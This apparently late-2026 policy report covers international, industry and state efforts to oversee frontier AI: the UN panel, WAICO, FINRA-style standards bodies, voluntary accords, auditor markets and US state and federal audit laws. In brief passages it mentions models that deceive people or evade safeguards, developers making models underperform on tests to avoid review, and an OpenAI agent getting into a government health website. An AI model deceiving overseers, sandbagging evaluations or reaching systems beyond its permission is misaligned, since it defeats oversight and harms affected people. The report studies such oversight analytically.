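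Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel warns about companies testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. This is true, but the panel explains why it had few alternatives. It could at least mark which findings depend on a company's own data.

They also ask why the report gives so much space to frontier models and catastrophic risk and less to the harms of existing systems, and they suspect that this reflects the interests of prominent members. Most groups outside government ranked safety first in the consultation, but this doesn't clearly justify the report's emphasis, because "safety" in their submissions could mean either a chatbot harming a teenager or a loss of control over AI.

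Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, deliberations and disagreements. They also call for public declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts, and pooled funding, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. Dignum, a co-author, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes from a supporter of the idea.

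Most of these changes would make the panel more independent without reducing its political support. Britain asked for several of them in the February debate, when its representative urged members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. But the United States objected before the panel had published anything, arguing that the UN should not be doing this work at all, so better procedures would not resolve that objection.

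### What smaller groups gain and lose

Several channels with fewer members have grown up around the UN process, and each can do things that the Dialogue cannot.

An international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It now describes its work mainly as measurement and evaluation. Its members are mostly governments with their own technical staff, so they can compare testing methods in detail that would be impossible among 160 delegations. The American institute has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate models before release, according to Tanner and colleagues. But one member's access does not automatically extend to the others, as Britain found when the White House reportedly asked companies to hold back their models. China is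 not a member, and Kenya is the only African member. Such a network can improve the science of testing, but countries outside it have little reason to accept its methods as their own.

China has led the creation of a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among them. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Fudan University (2026) reports that at least seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

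WAICO is purely intergovernmental. The ministry describes it as an independent organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance, and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The ministry's announcement includes no voting rules, budget or power to inspect or penalise anyone. President Xi Jinping called the organisation an answer to the Global South, meaning developing countries broadly, in a speech reported by China's state news agency, Xinhua, in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

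Experts at a private meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members. They also said that few African countries had joined, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders. The experts observed that China has done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy. This helps to explain WAICO's appeal, because capacity is what governments told the UN they wanted most. China says that any country may join, but without the United States and Europe, WAICO cannot speak for most of the companies at the frontier.

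The smallest channel is between the United States and China. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries host about nine-tenths of the computing power that the UN panel counted, so an agreement to warn each other about a dangerous model could matter more than a declaration by all other countries. They can also discuss military AI, which the UN bodies are not allowed to do.

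When two countries negotiate alone, every other country loses its say and may not learn what the two have agreed. Voice of America reported in November that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had described an agreement between the two leaders to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks included that agreement.

Other countries had already seen that their access to AI could depend on decisions made elsewhere. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. The government imposed the suspension at its own discretion and lifted it the same way 18 days later. The UN could offer affected countries a place to complain, but it had no power to restore their access.

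### What governments could agree on in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The main difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes substantial agreement harder, because delegates tend to settle for the least that all of them can accept. The centre, a research institute at New York University, expects much to depend on the months between the two meetings. In a later piece, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), it advises the co-chairs to use the panel's findings to guide the consultations and the structure of the meeting.

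EJIL: Talk! recommends concentrating on access to AI technology and the ability to set conditions on that access because, in its view, this is the only recurring theme in the statements that could produce real commitments. It also matches what governments asked for in the consultation. But the countries that want access do not own most of the computing power or the leading models, and the government with the most to offer voted against the panel. A promise of access would achieve little unless American or Chinese companies, or their governments, helped to fund it.

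Costa Rica made a smaller proposal in Geneva, according to a United Nations transcript. It called for countries to agree on shared terms and comparable classes of risk before the 2027 meeting. This would require few resources and would be useful even if some powerful states stayed out. For example, if Kenya, Brazil and the European Union all meant the same thing by a "serious incident", they could combine their reports and notice a failure that looked isolated in each place. Companies would also have one definition to follow instead of three, which would give them a reason to adopt it before they had to.

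## Can AI companies set and enforce their own safety standards?

Some AI companies are planning their own standards while governments look for terms they can all accept. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA is private but gets most of its power from the government, whereas the companies' latest plan does not include the government.

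### How FINRA works

FINRA oversees about 3,000 brokerage firms. Congress created the basic arrangement in 1938, when it allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. The industry pays for FINRA, mainly through fees on member firms. Its staff write rules on how brokers must treat customers. They also inspect firms and bring cases against rule-breakers. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend a broker or bar someone from the industry for life.

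These penalties work because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a broker who dislikes a rule can't resign and keep trading.

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and can change them later. It also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from firms and brokers, who can then appeal to a federal court. Eastland and Cook, in a July 2026 article for Business Standard, describe the SEC as essentially outsourcing oversight. Courts have limited how much it can outsource. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

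The system can fail badly even with two regulators. The SEC and FINRA's predecessor both examined Bernard Madoff's firm, and neither discovered that he was paying earlier investors with new investors' money. The fraud came to light in 2008 because he confessed.

### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an AI version of FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He co-founded Google DeepMind, so he was proposing a regulator for his own company as well as its rivals.

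Under Hassabis's proposal, the US government would set up and oversee the body. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the body would need a lot of it to compete with AI companies for staff and to get computing power for large tests. Hassabis writes that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on an interview with him, goes further and describes a board with an independent majority. This matters because an independent majority could overrule the companies that pay for the body, while a minority could only advise or look for allies.

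The body would then choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt.

Developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Government agencies and the US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The body would consult the companies on the tests at first, but would eventually write its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every three months.

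"Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would seem to comply.

Later the review could become compulsory, and a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis thinks this could follow quickly once the tests prove "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide whether they are. Making the review compulsory would probably also take an act of Congress, as it did for brokers.

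Finally, if the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. FINRA disciplines individual firms but does not decide how fast the whole industry should move.

### How the plan lost its public supervisor

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day, according to TechCentral. The sudden shutdown of Anthropic's models in June had given the companies a new reason to want predictable rules.

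The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Eastland and Cook reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking, would help AI companies set the standards. The president had not yet reviewed the plan, and its funding, its tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear.

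Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a federal supervisor, but the plan stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Both accounts relay The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead without government oversight.

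The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself or leave testing to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members thought had too few resources. No one had set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

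The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but do not appear to have done so by early December. OpenAI's September statement, the clearest confirmation on the record, described a body the companies were still creating.

Three years earlier, the same companies and Microsoft had founded the Frontier Model Forum. Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, lists the Forum's tasks as advancing safety research, improving evaluations and building a public library of solutions. This work helps companies that are willing to act on safety but does little about the rest. Someone who had worked with the Forum was also sceptical of the new plan, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by creating another institution.

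### Amodei's case for an agency that can say no

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the three companies planning the Authority, but he publicly argues for stronger oversight. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares advanced AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. It proposes regulating AI as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

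Under his plan, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The testers could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights and report safety incidents promptly.

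Amodei's rules would apply to models based on the computing power used to train them, and Hassabis's based on their test scores. Computing power is easier to check, and a company knows its own figure before training ends. But a small, cleverly trained model could be dangerous even if its training used too little computing power for the rules to apply. Test scores measure ability more directly, though a developer might avoid review by making its model underperform on the tests.

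In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) recalls that his first essay of that name called for outside evaluators inside companies, with access like an employee's. It also asked democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. The second essay goes further and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. The proposal includes a power to block training as well as release, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. A company can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it, so a review tied to the release date would come too late.

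### Expertise, speed and who pays

Government salaries make it hard to hire the experts a regulator needs, and people who favour an industry body usually argue that only the companies can afford them. But the industry can pay for a regulator without running it, as American drug companies do through fees that fund the government's reviews of their drugs. The two designs could also use the same testers, since Hassabis wants help from national laboratories and outside auditors, and Amodei would allow private organisations to do the testing.

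Speed is a better argument for an industry body. It could replace an outdated test within weeks, whereas an American agency often takes years to write a rule, and Amodei himself complains that Congress can take several years to act. Congress could reduce the delay by writing the four risks into law and letting the agency update the tests. The industry has not been especially fast so far either. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his organization running within months, ideally before the end of 2026.

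### What happens to a company that refuses?

The Standards Authority could publish the name of a company that failed its tests, or expel it. Unlike an expelled broker, an expelled company could keep selling its product. Expulsion would hurt only if customers, insurers or governments made membership a condition of doing business.

Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow and former head of the US communications regulator, made this objection to Hassabis's voluntary phase. According to TechCentral, he argued that the Basel banking committee and the Financial Action Task Force succeeded because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. The Basel committee has no legal power of its own, and its standards bind banks once national regulators adopt them. AI standards could work the same way, with companies writing the tests and governments imposing the penalties.

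At least one government may soon be able to set and enforce safety standards for AI companies. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for compulsory safety rules and a new regulator for every frontier developer operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government hasn't published a draft law or said which models the rules would cover. On the same day, it released recommendations from a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. It called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, which is a reason to doubt that companies will report their failures well when no law requires it.

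Purely voluntary supervision has a discouraging precedent in finance. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks under a programme that they could leave at any time. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt and two of the others had agreed to sell themselves to commercial banks. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said the crisis had shown that voluntary regulation does not work. But banks under compulsory supervision, including the savings bank Washington Mutual, failed in the same crisis, so a regulator with legal power may still not use it well.

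### Capture by the companies, or by the White House

The Standards Authority would start with far fewer members than FINRA. No single broker can threaten FINRA's budget by withdrawing, but if three companies split the Authority's costs equally, each would supply a third of its budget. An independent board helps, but it would still know that one company could force it to dismiss much of its staff by withdrawing.

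It may also be hard to find independent people. According to 李, the possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. Some of these possible advisers had not yet been approached. One person with such ties might give excellent advice, but a board full of them would have trouble convincing outsiders that it was independent.

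The founders might also write rules that suit them and burden their competitors. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments but could have to meet the standards later. Some people in the industry worry that those developers, especially the open-source ones, would have little say in writing the standards. For instance, a standard that required a company to be able to switch off its model at any time would rule out open weights.

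An agency can also be captured by the industry it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the government did. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency short of experts would also be tempted to let companies check themselves.

The main argument against giving the power to Washington is political capture. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The suspension of Anthropic's models gives some support to this concern. TechCentral reports that the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned afterwards that the government could use export controls against any company that became "inconvenient". Amodei's plan limits the agency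 to four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism. A private body wouldn't remove the problem, because the government would keep its export-control powers.

### Antitrust law and a coordinated slowdown

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Companies can usually agree on a common safety test, but rivals that agreed to delay their next models would take a much bigger legal risk.

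AI companies that agree on safety standards might violate antitrust law even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

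Public supervision can help protect an industry body from antitrust liability. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could be liable for making its members cut off a Texas broker's private wires without a hearing, partly because the SEC had no power to review the decision. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange to fix commission rates because the SEC supervised them. A slowdown under Hassabis's original plan would therefore be easier to defend than one arranged by the Standards Authority alone. Amodei's plan would mostly avoid the problem, since a company that obeys a government order to wait is not conspiring with its rivals.

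### Developers outside the United States

Hassabis wants to test every frontier model, wherever it was made, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part. Once the test was compulsory, the United States could keep an untested Chinese service off its market, as could Amodei's agency, but neither could recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

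Delaying releases would shrink American companies' lead if Chinese developers didn't delay theirs too. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 30-day review would use up a twelfth to a sixth of that lead if the company did nothing else in the meantime. But the company could continue its own safety tests and other launch preparations during the review, so the loss would probably be smaller.

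Countries that use advanced AI but do not build it would gain little influence from either plan. TechCentral, a South African publication, notes that African governments would have no voice in the body that decides which models reach them. African countries might get safer models and fewer sudden shutdowns, but the decision would still be made in the United States.

### What companies have promised so far

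On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promises to hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

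Six AI CEOs signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord, which he called "morally binding" but which is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own directors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord's terms partly as an instruction to companies to police themselves.

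The accord could still have some legal effect. A company that falsely tells customers or investors it has these controls may be liable for misleading them. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November, so it is now accountable to more people.

In November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed a separate pledge called the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

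The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are less demanding. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held in Scotland in September and the confidential discussions that followed. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop them, according to HeadTopics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026). The ten principles include prudence at the frontier, fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and human responsibility for the highest-stakes decisions. They do not aim to prescribe a system of regulation, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). If a company endorsed prudence at the frontier and then released a model that its rivals considered reckless, the principles would provide no way to settle the dispute.

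More specific promises are easier to check. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the commitment in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says the companies have not given evaluators everything it implied, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

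Anthropic made the most demanding recent promise when it decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January, but the company itself will judge that.

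The delay alone may do little to slow the field, because Anthropic's rivals can keep training and no pledge they have signed obliges them to wait. It could still achieve its stated purpose, since six weeks of security work might stop someone from stealing the next model.

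## Can private auditors check AI companies on the public's behalf?

The White House accord lets each AI company choose its own auditor. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might accredit auditors, but the companies are setting it up. A government could instead decide who is fit to audit, and California passed a law to do this in September 2026. The auditors California approves, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), can be businesses, non-profits or universities.

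### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs comes largely from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and is now at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who also had a post at OpenAI. They thought governments understood AI too poorly to write detailed technical rules, but didn't want companies to write their own.

In this system, a government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators then work out how to achieve it. One might write rules and inspect companies, while another might build software that monitors the cars. Each has to convince the government that its method works before it gets a licence. Every car company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The government keeps checking the results and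 can suspend or revoke a licence.

The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience. They shouldn't be able to compete by being lenient, because one that misses the government's target loses its licence.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) applies this approach to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks models to find out what harm they can be made to do. A panel of experts would license firms whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model doesn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would also decide what counts as high confidence, and could raise that standard as testing improved.

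Like the British MPs, Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. They contrast AI with steam boilers, for which a private institute published safety standards in 1836. There was little need for a vote on the goal of those standards, because almost everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Political questions are hard to separate from technical ones, though, as their own bioweapon example shows. They let the expert panel decide whether 95% certainty about a bioweapon is enough, which is a political question.

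The market is meant to attract investment in oversight. If every developer has to buy oversight, investors have a reason to fund better methods, including AI tools for auditors. Engineers who know a company's systems could leave and start a firm that audits them. The government would also have fewer organizations to supervise, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies.

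But Hadfield and Clark accept that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI, and not many more than that build frontier AI. An auditing firm with only three clients would depend on each of them as heavily as the Standards Authority would on its founders.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's law began as a bill that would have given developers much more legal protection. Under the version that State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in early 2025, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have had a complete defence in court unless its misconduct was intentional.

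The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrates what this could mean. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable.

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of others would qualify. The attorney general could not have changed a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. The committee feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards.

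Business groups and consumer lawyers opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that its terms were vague and worried that the certifiers would exclude industry. Consumer lawyers and children's advocates objected mainly to the immunity. Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that independent experts could keep up with AI in a way that ordinary agencies could not.

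The shield had some justification, because companies need a reason to volunteer for an audit. The committee thought the trust of customers and government buyers might be reason enough. McNerney agreed to weaken the shield so that a court would presume a certified developer had taken due care, but an injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence.

By the summer of 2026, the bill no longer included the shield and instead proposed a seven-member state commission. The commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with the law and a higher one for IVOs to apply. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. The final bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on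 9 September, did not include the commission either.

### What an auditor must show to qualify

The signed law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the job to California's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. Newsom has since ordered it to finish by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

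The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, explain how it measures them, and employ enough people with technical expertise. It must also consider whether the applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it audits. An IVO can lose its status for reasons including misleading audit reports, poor records, weak cybersecurity, or a conflict that impairs its independence.

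The company under audit may pay the IVO at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

The agency must also convene working groups on standards and criteria, and report their findings to the legislature. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Unions and consumer groups have no guaranteed place in them, though the agency must consult such organizations "as appropriate". Including rivals may help, since an engineer from one company can point out when another company proposes a test that its own model already passes, but all the companies would still benefit from lenient auditors. The working groups only advise the agency, which makes the decision.

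SB 813 explicitly allows anyone to develop or sell AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. This is a large departure from Clark and Hadfield, who relied on compulsory purchases to create the market. An investor considering a new auditing firm in California has to guess how many developers will want an audit.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the law as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the law a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

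The remaining incentive is a modest advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The company could show the jury a good audit, and the patient could reply that the company ignored hundreds of complaints after the audit. An audit might also hurt the company if it recorded a weakness that nobody fixed. Some companies may therefore prefer a less thorough auditor, or none.

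The public may not learn much from the audits that do take place. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish what an audit found.

### A register of auditors, and two other states

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws must first join a state register. Mondaq reports that Newsom's order means the register will open earlier, in 2027. Most companies still won't have to hire an auditor. But SB 1119, signed a day later, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

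Registered auditors can't audit their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

The rules are weaker on auditors taking jobs with companies they have audited. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only forbids seeking or accepting a job during the audit. An auditor could apparently sign a favourable report and accept a job with the company within days, provided the two sides had not discussed it before.

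Other states are moving more cautiously. Virginia so far has only directed a state commission to study IVOs. Connecticut has created a multiyear pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, certification by one of these IVOs would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

### When it pays an auditor to be lenient

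Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem in a company's model. If it reports the problem, the company will hire someone else next year and the auditor will lose a $2 million fee. If it stays quiet, it keeps the fee, but the state may find out and cancel its designation, which is worth $10 million in future business.

If the chance of losing the designation is 10%, the expected loss from keeping quiet is $1 million, so the auditor comes out $1 million ahead. At 30%, the expected loss is $3 million, and the auditor ends up $1 million behind. The break-even point is 20%. These numbers are invented and leave out honesty, professional pride and lawsuits, all of which make leniency less attractive. But the example shows why California's ban on fees that depend on the result is only a partial answer, since the auditor's fee here is fixed and the temptation comes from next year's contract.

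Deterrence depends on the chance that the state both discovers a lenient audit and acts on it. If the agency catches half of lenient audits but cancels the designation in only a third of those cases, the chance is about 17%, and leniency is still profitable. Deterrence is harder in a voluntary system. If few companies want an IVO, the designation might be worth only $4 million, and the state would then have to catch and punish more than half of lenient auditors to deter them.

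Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, faced similar incentives. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead, and around the same time American regulators began writing approved agencies' ratings into their rules. A borrower therefore needed a rating, paid for it, and could choose which agency gave it. Enron had high ratings until shortly before its bankruptcy in 2001. In 2008, whole classes of mortgage-backed securities fell abruptly from the top rating to junk.

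Everyone could see those failures, but Clark and Hadfield point out that a threat to withdraw the big agencies' approved status wasn't credible because so many financial rules depended on their ratings. They also cite a study finding that Standard & Poor's, after errors damaged its reputation, recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. The customers it had to win back were the ones it was judging, so concern for its reputation didn't keep it honest in the way people often expect with auditors.

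California's law is better on paper, because an IVO has to submit its methods when it applies. In contrast, a 2006 statute forbade the American securities regulator to regulate how credit rating agencies arrived at their ratings. California's agency will still need enough staff to check the methods it receives. One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing workers who acted on the FAA's behalf, and reviewed only nine of them in fiscal year 2014. That rate of about 2% is far below the break-even point in the example.

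Medical devices offer a more hopeful comparison. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States agreed to accept a single private audit of a manufacturer's quality controls, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. An auditor that loses its approval can lose business in all five countries, so the approval is worth more. In the example, a designation worth $50 million would reduce the break-even point to 4%. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, but this shows only that manufacturers found the programme convenient. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say whether it worked.

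A government could also change who pays. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimates a developer's risks loses its own money. This seems promising for ordinary accidents, but less so for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer, or for harm that nobody can trace to a particular model. Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that governments fund evaluators directly or pool contributions from several sources. The simplest change might be for the agency to assign auditors, so that a company couldn't punish a strict one by switching to another.

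### Who checks in Illinois, Australia and Congress

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law, SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

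Each company hires its own auditor and must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary. Much of the law requires a company to write a safety framework and follow it, so a company with an undemanding framework might pass easily.

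There are three main proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how the government would find out that a model is dangerous.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who checks | What can follow |
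|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Law; criteria due in 2027 | An IVO, if the company wants one | The audit counts as evidence in court |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | An independent auditor whom the company must hire | State officials can read the report |
| Australia | Announced in November 2026, no draft law | A new public regulator; any role for private auditors is unclear | Compulsory rules, with details to come |
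| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Licensed IVOs whom the company must hire | The federal regulator could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal by Senator Adam Schiff | The government, before release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The regulator could block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, comes closest to a regulatory market, because large developers would have to buy audits from licensed firms. An earlier draft called for IVOs to verify compliance twice a year, with access to staff and unredacted records. A federal centre would have received the results and could have referred problems to the attorney general. But regulatory markets depend on the government setting the target, and Transformer reports that Trahan's revised bill contains no binding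 federal safety standards. An auditor could therefore find that a company manages its risks as it promised, even if no one has decided whether that promise is good enough.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay the release. If the regulator had only the power to block releases, it would have to act before the model came out, and a delay would favour the company.

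The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see a dangerous model while it was still in internal use. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which is almost the reverse of the shield in California's first bill. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

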